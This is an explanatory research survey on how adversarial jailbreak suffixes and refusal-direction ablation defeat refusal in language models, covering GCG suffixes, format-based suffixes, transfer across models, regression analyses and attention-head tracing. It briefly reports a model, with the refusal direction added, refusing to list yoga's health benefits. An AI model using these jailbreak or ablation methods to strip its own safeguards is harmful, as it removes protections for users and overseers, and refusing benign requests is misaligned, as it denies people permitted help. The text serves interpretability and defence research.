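Robust training, or adversarial training, penalizes the network's errors on the worst small perturbation of each image. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in a simple statistical model, this is equivalent to adding variance to the measurements, which has the largest effect on those that vary little. In the example above, the variances are 1 and 0.01. If robust training raises them to 2.6 and 1.1, the weights change from 1 and 10 to about 0.38 and 0.09, so the classifier now relies mainly on the first measurement.

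This affects how a perturbation looks because the search follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the output most. Before robust training, the gradient points almost entirely along the second measurement, where the classes barely differ. Afterwards, it points closer to the line between the two class averages, so a step along it makes an image of one class look more like the other. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) reports a similar effect in feature visualization, where images optimized for one neuron showed recognizable textures in adversarially trained networks but not in normally trained ones.

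A legible pattern from a robust network is therefore reasonable evidence about the features that network uses, but not about those used by a standard network trained on the same data. Ilyas and colleagues warn that penalizing unnatural-looking inputs can hide features a standard network uses.

Universal perturbations can be fairly legible even without robust training. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) optimized them towards ten broad ImageNet classes and could make out dog heads, birds and the outlines of cars. Among randomly selected patches of these perturbations, the most effective also looked most like the target class. Perturbations fitted to single images had no recognizable parts, and shifting them by more than eight pixels reduced their success rate to chance.

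Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations, though more legible, carry less information about the classes than single-image ones. When they repeated the relabelling experiment on these ten classes, networks trained with single-image perturbations reached 74.5 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs, while those trained with universal ones reached 23.2 percent. Accuracy was 57.4 percent for perturbations fitted to eight images and 21.8 percent for those fitted to 32. Requiring one pattern to work on many images evidently excludes most of the subtle signals that a classifier uses. A universal input may reveal what is easiest to exploit everywhere, which is only a small part of what the network has learned.

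### Testing an interpretation with natural objects

People can misread a pattern they recognize, because the part they recognize may not be the part that affects the network. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) addressed this by turning each interpretation into a prediction. They optimized the internal activations of an image generator instead of individual pixels, which produced patches with describable shapes and colours. Each patch had to work on many source images and in different positions.

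Patches that made a classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles. This suggested that the network associates the combination of a bee and colourful balls with the class "fly". To test the idea, the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier was 55 percent confident that the original picture showed a bee, and 97 percent confident that the edited one showed a fly. The researchers call this a copy/paste attack, and it works only if a person has understood the error well enough to reproduce it with a natural object.

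Patches optimized to turn traffic lights into flies looked different from patches optimized to turn bees into flies, so the patterns depend on the source image as well as the target. This may give the method an advantage over feature visualization, which ignores the source. When the researchers tried to make the network mistake Indian elephants for African ones, an approach based on feature visualization yielded no useful objects to paste into the images.

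Casper and colleagues describe their evaluation as a proof of concept. They tried up to ten natural objects for most attacks and displayed the six most affected images out of 50, so the examples do not show how often an interpretation is correct. Still, the procedure is a good standard for interpreting suffixes. An analyst who thinks a suffix has a certain meaning should be able to produce the same effect by other means.

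### Unreadable suffixes

Searches for adversarial text usually return nonsense, partly because of the search method. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that an influential 2019 method by Wallace and colleagues produces nonsensical phrases because it updates each token separately. Later work by Song and colleagues improved on this by generating all the tokens together. Whether people can read a string is therefore weak evidence of whether the model can extract something meaningful from it.

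*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) looked for hidden meaning in gibberish strings that made GPT-2, an early language model, produce racist text. In the model's embedding space, where nearby points tend to have similar meanings, the strings lay close to the text they had been optimized to produce and to other racist sentences that the search had not used. The paper's hypothesis is that the model processes and continues the gibberish much as it would a meaningful hateful prompt.

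This is plausible for GPT-2, but closeness in embedding space does not prove that the similarity causes the output. The finding is also about the content of the text the strings were meant to produce. A universal jailbreak suffix has to work for requests on unrelated subjects, so any meaning it carries is more likely to be about how to answer.

### Suffixes extracted from harmless answers

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, tested whether a style of answering could weaken refusal. They had a language model answer 1,000 harmless prompts as either poems or numbered points. After filtering out harmful material, they optimized a suffix for each format that made a chat model reproduce these answers. The search used no harmful requests or refusals.

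The suffix optimized to produce poems made Llama-2-7B-Chat answer new harmless prompts in verse 88 percent of the time, and the suffix optimized to produce numbered points was about as reliable. The researchers then appended each suffix to 520 harmful requests. The poem suffix never got a harmful answer from Llama-2, while the suffix for numbered points got one for 67.8 percent of them.

Zhao and colleagues also optimized suffixes made of vectors that go directly into the network and need not correspond to real tokens. These were more effective, and they showed a clear difference between models:

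| Model | Attack success, poem suffix | Attack success, numbered-points suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.8% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.4% | 93.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.0% | 98.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 91.8% | 98.4% |

The poem suffix is a control for the numbered-points suffix. Both came from examples in which the model gives a helpful answer, so both could have encoded a general tendency to comply. But the poem suffix did not work on the two Llama models, so something about numbered points evidently matters for them. Both suffixes worked on Mistral and Vicuna, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from that of a general push to answer for those models.

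In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues optimized suffixes on harmful requests and answers, then tried them on harmless prompts. Several produced a recognizable style, such as simple computer code or constant repetition. One made Llama-2 answer in bullet points on 79 percent of harmless prompts and jailbroke it on 78 percent of harmful requests. The researchers suspect that the optimization led to this format because harmful requests often involve step-by-step instructions. They found these suffixes by inspecting replies manually, and not all suffixes had a noticeable style, so we do not know how common such suffixes are.

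They also applied Zhang and colleagues' correlation test to the model's final internal state. With the poem suffix, this state mainly followed the harmful request, but with the numbered-points suffix it followed the suffix more closely. Suffixes that GCG fitted to a single request also had a strong influence of their own, unlike perturbations fitted to a single image. This agrees with the earlier finding that such suffixes often work on other requests. Part of the correlation could arise because both inputs end in the same tokens, although a string of exclamation marks had almost no influence.

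The closest equivalent to a copy/paste test was to fine-tune models on harmless answers, without any suffix. After fine-tuning on answers written as numbered points, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 72.7 percent of harmful requests, compared with 4.9 percent after fine-tuning on poems and 0.5 percent after fine-tuning on randomly chosen harmless data. The same format therefore weakened refusal when it came from training instead of an optimized string, which supports the interpretation that the format itself matters.

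A universal suffix may encode a way of answering rather than anything specific to safety. If a suffix turns a pancake recipe into numbered steps and also gets a model to explain how to forge a document, its success on many harmful requests is weak evidence that it targets a dedicated refusal mechanism. An analyst cannot tell from the suffix's text whether the format also weakens the model's recognition of harm. Analysts should at least test every suffix on harmless requests to see whether the replies change in the same way.

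### How universality depends on safety training

"Universal" can also mean that a suffix works across models. Zou and colleagues had reported that suffixes optimized on some models could jailbreak others, which would suggest that they share a weakness. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this transfer on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They measured how much each suffix raised the attack success rate above the rate for the same requests without a suffix.

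Suffixes optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco models transferred to some models, but had no effect on average on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat or one of the Starling models, all of which had received safety training with human feedback or another preference method. Optimizing directly on models with such training was not reliable either. Three suffixes optimized on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points. Suffixes also did not transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2.

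Models that had learned to refuse only through supervised fine-tuning were much more vulnerable. Searches on them needed fewer steps, and most of the resulting suffixes also worked on new requests from five different domains. This weakness was not always visible in their responses to plain requests. For example, a Llama-2 base model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and a few hundred safety examples gave harmful answers to only 2.1 percent of unsafe requests without a suffix.

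It is less certain that preference training itself makes the difference, because the preference-trained models also differed from the others in their data and amount of safety training. Meade and colleagues showed that GCG rarely finds a suffix that works on these models in a few attempts, but they did not claim that none exists. The best of 1,000 GCG suffixes generated by Zhao and colleagues succeeded on 76.7 percent of harmful requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat, so effective suffixes exist for at least one such model. The journal version of the transfer study, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes more cautiously that suffixes are "not consistently transferable".

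Failure to transfer is also hard to interpret. Two models might implement refusal in the same way but split the suffix into different tokens or use different chat templates, and either difference could make the suffix fail on the second model. Later work therefore looked for predictors of success inside the network. Ball and colleagues found that better transfer to other requests correlated with both a stronger push away from the refusal direction and larger changes perpendicular to it.

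## Measuring what the input does to the refusal direction

Researchers can rarely tell from a suffix's wording whether it weakens refusal or gets an answer in some other way. They can instead run the model with and without the suffix and measure how far the model's activations move along the refusal direction. Effective suffixes generally move activations away from refusal, but how much of their success this shift explains varies widely between models.

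### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, then subtracted the average for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t)$$

Here $H$ and $B$ are the harmful and harmless instructions, and $x(t)$ is the activation vector for instruction $t$ at one layer and one token position. Averaging cancels most of the variation between individual instructions, such as topic, and keeps the systematic difference between the two sets.

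Each combination of layer and position yields a candidate direction, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues chose among them using a separate set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They picked the candidate whose removal most reduced the log-odds that the model would begin its reply with a typical refusal, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction had to make the model more likely than not to refuse harmless instructions, removing it could change the model's predictions on harmless instructions only slightly, and it could not come from the last fifth of the layers. A direction that close to the output might represent only the first word of a refusal, such as "I" in "I cannot".

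In nine of the 13 models, the selected direction came from the last template token. Its layer ranged from about a quarter to about three quarters of the way through the network.

The "refusal direction" is named for its effect when researchers manipulate it. Arditi and colleagues found it by comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones, so they acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. This comparison is closer to refusal itself, but a model refuses mostly the prompts it treats as harmful, so the resulting average will also mix the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse.

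### Removing and adding it

With $\hat{r} = r/\|r\|$ for the direction scaled to length one, the two interventions are

$$\text{ablation: } x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r} \qquad\qquad \text{addition: } x' = x + r$$

The dot product $\hat{r} \cdot x$, called the projection, measures how much of the direction is present in $x$. Ablation sets this projection to zero and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token position, so no part of the network could use it. When they added the direction instead, they did so only at the layer it came from, but at all token positions.

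The 13 open chat models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the refusal direction made all 13 models refuse less and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse more often on 100 harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

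Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. The evidence is good but uneven. When they added the direction during selection, the average log-odds of refusing a harmless instruction rose to 7.7 in Llama 3 8B but only to 0.1 in Llama 3 70B, where refusal was barely more likely than not.

Whether refusal required the direction also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9 percent of 159 requests when it had no system prompt, but to 22.6 percent when it had its default one, which tells it to be safe. Removing the direction from Qwen 7B had much the same effect with either Qwen's or Llama 2's system prompt. Llama 2 may therefore have another way to avoid harmful answers when instructed to.

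Ablation could also stop refusals by damaging the model. To check, the researchers ran standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics on models whose weights had been edited so that they could no longer write to the direction, an edit mathematically equivalent to ablation. Scores fell by less than 1 percent on average, although Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had some larger drops. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell in every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, so the direction may also affect how a model handles the sensitive questions it answers.

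Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, extended the result to models that pass information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. They translated the refusal direction from one model's activations into another's and removed it there. This raised attack success about as much as removing the second model's own direction, while removing translated random directions had a much smaller effect. The refusal direction is therefore unlikely to be a by-product of attention.

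Bosco and Srinivasan also found that directions estimated from a layer's new output could restore refusal under attack, while directions estimated from the accumulated residual stream led to degenerate text. This is hard to reconcile with the success of Arditi and colleagues, who used the residual stream. But Bosco and Srinivasan amplified the direction throughout a reply, and a vector that works for ablation may be too imprecise for that.

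### One suffix on one model

Arditi and colleagues then tested whether a jailbreak suffix affects the refusal direction. They took one effective suffix for Qwen 1.8B Chat and 128 harmful instructions that the model refuses. They ran each instruction unchanged, with the suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. They used 128 harmless instructions as a baseline.

The cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction is the projection divided by the length of the activation vector. At the last token of the prompt, this similarity was high for the harmful instructions and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions, and several attention heads that normally write to the direction contributed much less.

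The random suffixes rule out the explanation that any extra text after a request weakens the signal. They do not control for optimization, because the adversarial suffix differs from them both in being optimized and in stopping refusal. Optimized suffixes that fail to stop refusal would make a better comparison.

With 128 instructions, there is little doubt that this suffix suppresses the direction on a variety of requests, but the experiment tested only one suffix. If 30 percent of effective suffixes did not suppress the direction, a researcher who picked one at random would still have a 70 percent chance of picking one that does. The experiment shows that suppression can accompany a jailbreak, but not how often it does, either in this very small model or in others. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

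The experiment also recorded activations without changing them. Ablation shows that a model stops refusing when it loses the direction everywhere, but the suffix caused only a partial loss, measured at one token. The suffix may have acted earlier, for instance by making the request look harmless, which would then have lowered the similarity. However, Arditi and colleagues cite earlier research in which adversarial suffixes did not significantly alter a model's representation of harmfulness. If that also holds for Qwen, the suffix interferes with refusal but leaves the recognition of harm largely intact.

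Cosine similarity falls when the projection onto the refusal direction shrinks, but also when the rest of the vector grows. If an activation of length 10 points exactly along the refusal direction, adding a change of length 10 at right angles to it leaves the projection at 10 but lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.71. To learn whether a suffix reduces the refusal signal or adds something else alongside it, researchers need to measure the projection and the rest of the vector separately.

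### Three measurements

Ball and colleagues made this separation in their study of transfer. The 2026 revision covers 10,000 suffixes and 990,000 request-suffix pairs for each of four models. They measured three quantities for each pair, all at the layer where the refusal direction was most effective.

Let $a_i$ be the activation at the end of request $i$, and $a_{ij}$ the activation when suffix $j$ follows the request. If the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ has length one, the three numbers are

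$$s_i = a_i \cdot \hat{r}, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = a_i \cdot \hat{r} - a_{ij} \cdot \hat{r}, \qquad \delta_{ij} = \left\| P(a_{ij}) - P(a_i) \right\|$$

where $P(a) = a - (a \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$ is what remains of a vector after ablation. Refusal connectivity, $s_i$, measures how strongly the request activates the direction on its own. Suffix push, $\Delta_{ij}$, is the amount by which the suffix lowers this activation. Orthogonal shift, $\delta_{ij}$, is the size of the change in everything else.

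For example, in an invented model with only two dimensions, the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a harmful request produces the activation (6, 8). The refusal connectivity is their dot product, 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10. The activation lies exactly along the refusal direction, so ablating that direction would leave (0, 0).

An adversarial suffix changes the activation to (1, 3), which has a projection of 0.6 + 2.4 = 3. The push is therefore 10 − 3 = 7. Ablating the new activation leaves (−0.8, 0.6), a vector of length 1, so the orthogonal shift is 1. A random suffix changes the activation to (5.4, 8.2), which gives a projection of 9.8, a push of only 0.2, and an orthogonal shift of 0.6.

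| Input | Activation | Projection | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | (6, 8) | 10 | – | – |
| With adversarial suffix | (1, 3) | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| With random suffix | (5.4, 8.2) | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The adversarial suffix changes the activation mainly along the refusal direction, while the random suffix changes it mainly perpendicular to that direction. If this model refuses whenever the projection exceeds 5, only the adversarial suffix stops it from refusing. Cosine similarity would show little of the difference, because it is still 0.95 with the adversarial suffix.

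Ball and colleagues also made a comparison that the earlier experiment lacked. For each model, they plotted similarity to the refusal direction across the layers for the three most successful and the three least successful suffixes from the same search. The successful suffixes clearly reduced the similarity, while the unsuccessful ones barely did, so optimization alone does not suppress the direction.

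### How well the measurements predict success

A strict one-direction account makes a simple prediction. If refusal depends only on the projection that remains after the suffix, $s_i - \Delta_{ij}$, then the log-odds of a jailbreak should be

$$\log \frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = b - k\,(s_i - \Delta_{ij}) = b - k\,s_i + k\,\Delta_{ij}$$

for some constants $b$ and $k > 0$. Connectivity should reduce success and push should increase it. Orthogonal shift should make no difference once we know the other two.

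Ball and colleagues tested the three measures together in a logistic regression. They included the product of each pair of measures and gave each request and each suffix its own baseline success rate. A language model judged the replies, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65 percent of 2,000 sampled replies, so judging errors are probably a minor problem. Each coefficient in the table gives the change in the log-odds of success when a measure rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their average.

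| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Marginal R² | Conditional R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 0.688 | 0.837 |
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 0.495 | 0.871 |
| Llama-2-7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 0.592 | 0.833 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.194 | 0.661 |

Connectivity and push have the predicted signs in all four models, and all of these coefficients are statistically significant except connectivity in Llama 3.2. Push is the strongest predictor except in Vicuna, where connectivity has a larger coefficient. For a typical request and suffix in Qwen, one extra standard deviation of push raises the predicted chance of success from about 3 to 39 percent. In Llama 3.2, it nearly triples the predicted chance, from 0.14 to 0.41 percent, but such a suffix would still almost always fail.

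The evidence on connectivity is weaker than the number of pairs suggests. The value of $s_i$ is the same for every suffix tried on a request, so the coefficient is based on 100 requests per model. The results for push are more reliable because push differs from pair to pair.

Similarity in meaning between the original and the new request was a weak predictor by itself, and it added very little when Ball and colleagues put it into the same regression. Its coefficients were 0.25 for Qwen and Llama 3.2, 0.62 for Llama 2 and −0.05 for Vicuna, and the marginal R² changed by no more than 0.016 in any model.

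The pattern also partly held between models. For suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2 and tested on Qwen, all three coefficients had the same signs as within Qwen, although the marginal R² was only 0.354. Too few suffixes optimized on Qwen succeeded on Llama 3.2 for any coefficient to reach significance.

### What the unexplained variance means

R² is the share of variation that a statistical model accounts for. The regression has two versions because some of the variation comes from the measures and some from the separate baselines for requests and suffixes. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, define them as

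$$R^2_{\text{marginal}} = \frac{\sigma^2_f}{\sigma^2_f + \sigma^2_b + \sigma^2_e}, \qquad R^2_{\text{conditional}} = \frac{\sigma^2_f + \sigma^2_b}{\sigma^2_f + \sigma^2_b + \sigma^2_e}$$

where $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance due to the measures, $\sigma^2_b$ the variance due to the baselines, and $\sigma^2_e$ what is left. The marginal value of 0.688 for Qwen means that the three measures and their products account for 68.8 percent of the variance in the log-odds. It does not mean that they correctly predict 68.8 percent of jailbreaks.

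Even the percentage of variance explained, R², depends on a convention. A success or failure has no natural residual variance on the log-odds scale, so statisticians assign one. A common choice is the constant $\pi^2/3$, about 3.3. The alternative, $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the success rate, is never below 4 and reaches about 21 when 5 percent of attempts succeed. When jailbreaks are rare, the alternative would give a much lower R².

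The ratio of $\sigma^2_f$ to $\sigma^2_b$ avoids this problem because it does not involve the residual. By this measure, the three geometric quantities account for about 4.6 times as much variance as the baselines in Qwen, 2.5 times as much in Llama 2 and 1.3 times as much in Vicuna. In Llama 3.2 they account for only 0.4 times as much, so the identity of the request and the suffix matters more in that model than these quantities do.

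This is a problem for the claim that a single number, measured at one place, determines whether a model refuses, but less of a problem for the idea that refusal works through one direction. Ball and colleagues measured the projection at only one token and one layer, and a suffix might lower it elsewhere. The estimated direction is also imperfect, and noise in a predictor usually weakens its apparent effect. Finally, an attack counted as successful only if the model gave a harmful answer. Llama 3.2 has only a billion parameters, so it may sometimes fail to produce one even when it does not refuse, and this would show up as a difference between requests.

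Some of the remaining variance could come from a separate mechanism. A suffix that makes the model answer in numbered points, like those Zhao and colleagues studied, might succeed because of the answer's format, without lowering the projection much. The regression cannot distinguish this effect from measurement error.

A high R² would not settle the matter either, because the projection at the end of the prompt is likely to fall whenever the model is about to comply, whatever the reason. A strong correlation with success is therefore compatible with several upstream causes. R² can also be high when no measure has a significant effect, as with suffixes moved from Qwen to Llama 3.2, where the conditional R² was 0.983 although hardly any attack worked. This case illustrates why Nakagawa and colleagues warn against using R² to judge the quality of a statistical model.

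### Why the orthogonal term changes sign

The strict one-direction account predicts a coefficient of zero for orthogonal shift. The coefficients are positive in Qwen and Llama 3.2 and negative in Vicuna and Llama 2. All four are statistically significant, but with 990,000 pairs even tiny effects would be significant.

The negative regression coefficients mean that, among pairs with the same push, a larger orthogonal shift went with less success in Vicuna and Llama 2. This is surprising because when Ball and colleagues plotted orthogonal shift by itself, suffixes with a larger average shift transferred better in all four models. But the plots don't hold push constant. A suffix that changes the activations a lot will often have both a large push and a large orthogonal shift, so a plot of one measure also includes the effect of the other.

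Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, describe such reversals in medical research. In their simulated data, birth weight has a correlation of 0.11 with adult blood pressure and 0.52 with adult weight, and adult weight has a correlation of 0.50 with blood pressure. Once the analysis includes adult weight, the standardized coefficient for birth weight becomes

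$$\frac{0.11 - 0.52 \times 0.50}{1 - 0.52^2} \approx -0.21$$

People who were heavier at birth have slightly higher blood pressure overall, but lower blood pressure than others of the same adult weight. Tu and colleagues stress that we cannot determine which comparison is right from the data alone, because that depends on what causes what. The same is true here. If the push and the orthogonal shift are two effects of a single change earlier in the network, a suffix may not be able to vary one while holding the other fixed.

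The sign of the orthogonal shift coefficient also changed between versions of the study. The first version had only one suffix per request for Vicuna and Llama 2, and its regression gave coefficients of 0.27 and 1.20. These became −0.78 and −0.28 after Ball and colleagues added suffixes and allowed for separate baselines. The sign can also change within a model, depending on the size of the push. In Qwen, the product of push and orthogonal shift has a coefficient of −0.91, so the effect of orthogonal shift falls from 0.29 at an average push to 0.29 − 0.91 = −0.62 at one standard deviation above average. In Llama 2, it rises from −0.28 to 0.12. Ball and colleagues advise against reading much into the signs of the product coefficients, and the main coefficients for orthogonal shift deserve similar caution.

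A real effect is still plausible, and it could hinder or help the attack. For a given push, a larger change elsewhere could make the model lose track of the request, so that it neither refuses nor gives a useful harmful answer. Or it could help the attack by making an agreeable opening more likely. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports further directions that control refusal, and the larger change might include movement along them.

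Orthogonal shift cannot separate these possibilities because it measures the size of a change but not its direction. A real model has thousands of dimensions at right angles to the refusal direction, and the measure combines the changes in all of them into one number. Suppose one suffix moves the activations by 5 units towards answering in verse, and another moves them by 5 units towards answering in numbered steps. Both have an orthogonal shift of 5, even if only the second makes a harmful answer more likely. A coefficient for this measure averages over the mix of changes caused by a particular model's suffixes, so its sign could differ between two models that implement refusal in the same way.

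## Tracing the route from the input to the decision to refuse

The suffix lowers the projection onto the refusal direction, but the drop alone doesn't show how this happens. To find the route, researchers identify the parts of the network that carry information from the suffix to where the projection drops. They then cut or weaken those parts and check whether the attack still works. For suffixes found by GCG, the best-supported route runs through the attention of the last few template tokens.

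Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* that a suffix placed after a request cannot change anything the model computes at the request's tokens, because tokens cannot attend to later tokens. The suffix can affect the reply only through attention. Either the template tokens attend to the suffix and pass on information from it, or the reply tokens attend to it directly.

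### Eight attention heads in a small model

Arditi and colleagues looked for the components behind the fall they had measured in Qwen 1.8B Chat. Because the residual stream is a sum, the projection onto the refusal direction has one term per component:

$$\hat{r} \cdot x = \hat{r} \cdot e + \sum_{h} \hat{r} \cdot a_h + \sum_{l} \hat{r} \cdot m_l$$

Here $e$ is the original token vector, $a_h$ the output of attention head $h$, and $m_l$ the output of the MLP in layer $l$. Direct feature attribution ranks components by the size of their terms. Arditi and colleagues selected the eight heads with the largest terms on harmful instructions and recorded where those heads attended from the last token of the prompt.

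Without a suffix, the eight heads attended mainly to the instruction, which contains the harmful content. The adversarial suffix shifted much of this attention to itself, far more than a random suffix of the same length did. Arditi and colleagues describe this as the suffix hijacking the heads' attention. The shift accompanied the drop in what these heads write to the refusal direction.

The researchers generated 100 suffixes, each optimized for a single request, and studied the one that worked on a wide range of requests. They did not test whether the shift in attention caused the drop in output.

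The suffix could have lowered the heads' output in at least two ways. It could have diluted the refusal signal by drawing attention away from the request, or opposed the signal by supplying negative values along the refusal direction. Suppose a head gives 80 percent of its attention to the request, whose tokens each supply a value of 2 along that direction, and 20 percent to tokens that supply nothing. Its output along the direction is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. A suffix that supplies nothing could lower the output to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 by taking 70 percent of the attention and leaving only 20 percent for the request. A suffix that supplies −2 could have the same effect with only 30 percent of the attention. If the request kept 50 percent, the output would be 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4.

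As evidence of dilution, *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that models attend less to the unsafe request during a jailbreak, and that two existing defences worked better the more they restored this attention. It proposes a defence that divides the attention scores for the user's prompt by a temperature below 1 before they become weights. This concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens, so it helps only if the request's tokens still score higher than the attack's.

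There is also evidence that the text added by an attack can counteract some heads' response to a harmful request. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) studied requests that a model refused without an attack but answered with one. About 10,000 attack samples yielded 378 such pairs for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B. Some heads in early layers responded to plain harmful requests but much less to the attacked versions. The researchers split these heads' output by source token and traced the drop to negative contributions from the added text. The attacks included rewritten prompts and long series of examples as well as GCG suffixes, so the finding may not apply equally to suffixes.

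*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* combines the two explanations. An attention sink is a token that receives disproportionately high attention from later tokens, and tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks. According to the study, these sinks also change the residual stream along the refusal direction, and the changes accumulate over the layers and weaken the refusal signal. Reducing the influence of the sinks lowered attack success, by 84 percent in the largest case. This result is stronger evidence than a recorded attention pattern because it comes from an intervention.

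### Cutting the path from the suffix to the template

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the route on a much larger scale. They used the 1,200 suffixes and 741 harmful instructions for Gemma-2-2B with which they had measured universality, and selected 1,000 successful attacks for attention knockout. This technique blocks one group of tokens from attending to another. An attention head calculates a score $z_{ij}$ for each pair of positions and converts the scores into weights:

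$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{z_{ik}}}$$

Setting $z_{ij}$ to minus infinity makes the weight zero, so position $i$ receives nothing directly from position $j$. The remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one.

When the researchers blocked the final template tokens from attending to the suffix, the attacks lost most of their effect, even though the reply tokens could still attend to the suffix directly. The successful attacks therefore depended on information that passed from the suffix to the template tokens before the model began its reply.

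GCG targets an agreeing opening, but the knockout still hindered the attacks when Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied such an opening themselves. The knockout therefore does not work only by preventing that opening. The template tokens must also carry something from the suffix that affects the rest of the reply.

Knockout tests whether a path is necessary. To test whether the information that reaches the template tokens is sufficient, the researchers used activation patching on 300 matched pairs of successful and failed attacks. When they copied the activations at those tokens from each successful run into its failed counterpart, the failed attacks became more likely to succeed. The two experiments are good evidence that the suffix's effect passes through these few positions, at least in this model.

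### What a knockout can show

An attention knockout needs a control that removes a similar amount of attention elsewhere, because any large disruption may change a model's behavior. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) used such a control to study prefilling, an attack in which someone else writes the first words of the model's reply. On 100 harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 3 percent of the time under this attack. Refusal rose to 24 percent when Kwon blocked the early tokens of the reply from attending to the supplied words, but was about 1 percent when Kwon removed the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt.

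Kwon repeated the experiment on the base version of the model, which has no safety training. The same knockout reduced harmful continuations from 64 to 25 percent, while the control left them at 64 percent. The attack therefore works mainly because language models continue the text they have been given, rather than because the supplied words suppress a safety mechanism. Safety training does affect what happens after the knockout, since the trained model tends to go back to refusing, while the base model's text deteriorates.

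The same caution applies to suffixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues showed that successful attacks depend on the path from the suffix to the template tokens, but any instruction at the end of a prompt probably influences the reply through those tokens too. The path may therefore be part of how a chat model processes any prompt, rather than part of refusal.

Kwon also found a weakness in patching. Replacing the state at the start of the attacked reply with an average state from harmful prompts restored refusal in every case, but so did an average state from harmless prompts. Disrupting the attack was therefore enough to make the model refuse again. This objection applies less to the patching result for suffixes, because disruption alone is unlikely to turn a refusal into a harmful answer. However, that patch could still transfer a general readiness to answer, whatever its cause.

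### The dominance score

Attention weights are a poor measure of influence because a head can attend strongly to a token and still copy very little from it. Ben-Tov and colleagues instead measured how much of the attention output at a template token comes from the suffix. Let $c_{ij}$ be the vector that position $j$ contributes to position $i$ in a given layer, added up over all heads, and let $a_i$ be the total:

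$$c_{ij} = \sum_h A^h_{ij}\, W^h_O W^h_V\, x_j, \qquad a_i = \sum_{j \le i} c_{ij}$$

The dominance score for a group of tokens $S$ is

$$D_S(i) = \frac{a_i \cdot \sum_{j \in S} c_{ij}}{\|a_i\|^2}$$

The score is the share of the total output that the group accounts for, measured along the direction of that output. For example, suppose the total output is (3, 4), with (3, 3) coming from the suffix and (0, 1) from the request. The score is (3 × 3 + 4 × 3)/25 = 0.84 for the suffix and 4/25 = 0.16 for the request. The groups' scores add up to one, but a single score can be negative or greater than one if some contributions cancel out.

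GCG suffixes had unusually high dominance scores at the template tokens. These scores also correlated with universality, or how many requests a suffix works on. The correlation was 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with a confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.62. This is substantial but accounts for only about 30 percent of the variance, so two suffixes with equally high dominance can still differ greatly in universality.

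More universal suffixes had higher dominance scores even when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at failed attempts, so strong dominance seems to be a property of the suffix rather than a by-product of success. They checked failed attempts separately because universal suffixes succeed more often. If the suffix's share of the output rose whenever the model was about to comply, these suffixes would have higher average scores even if dominance did nothing to help them.

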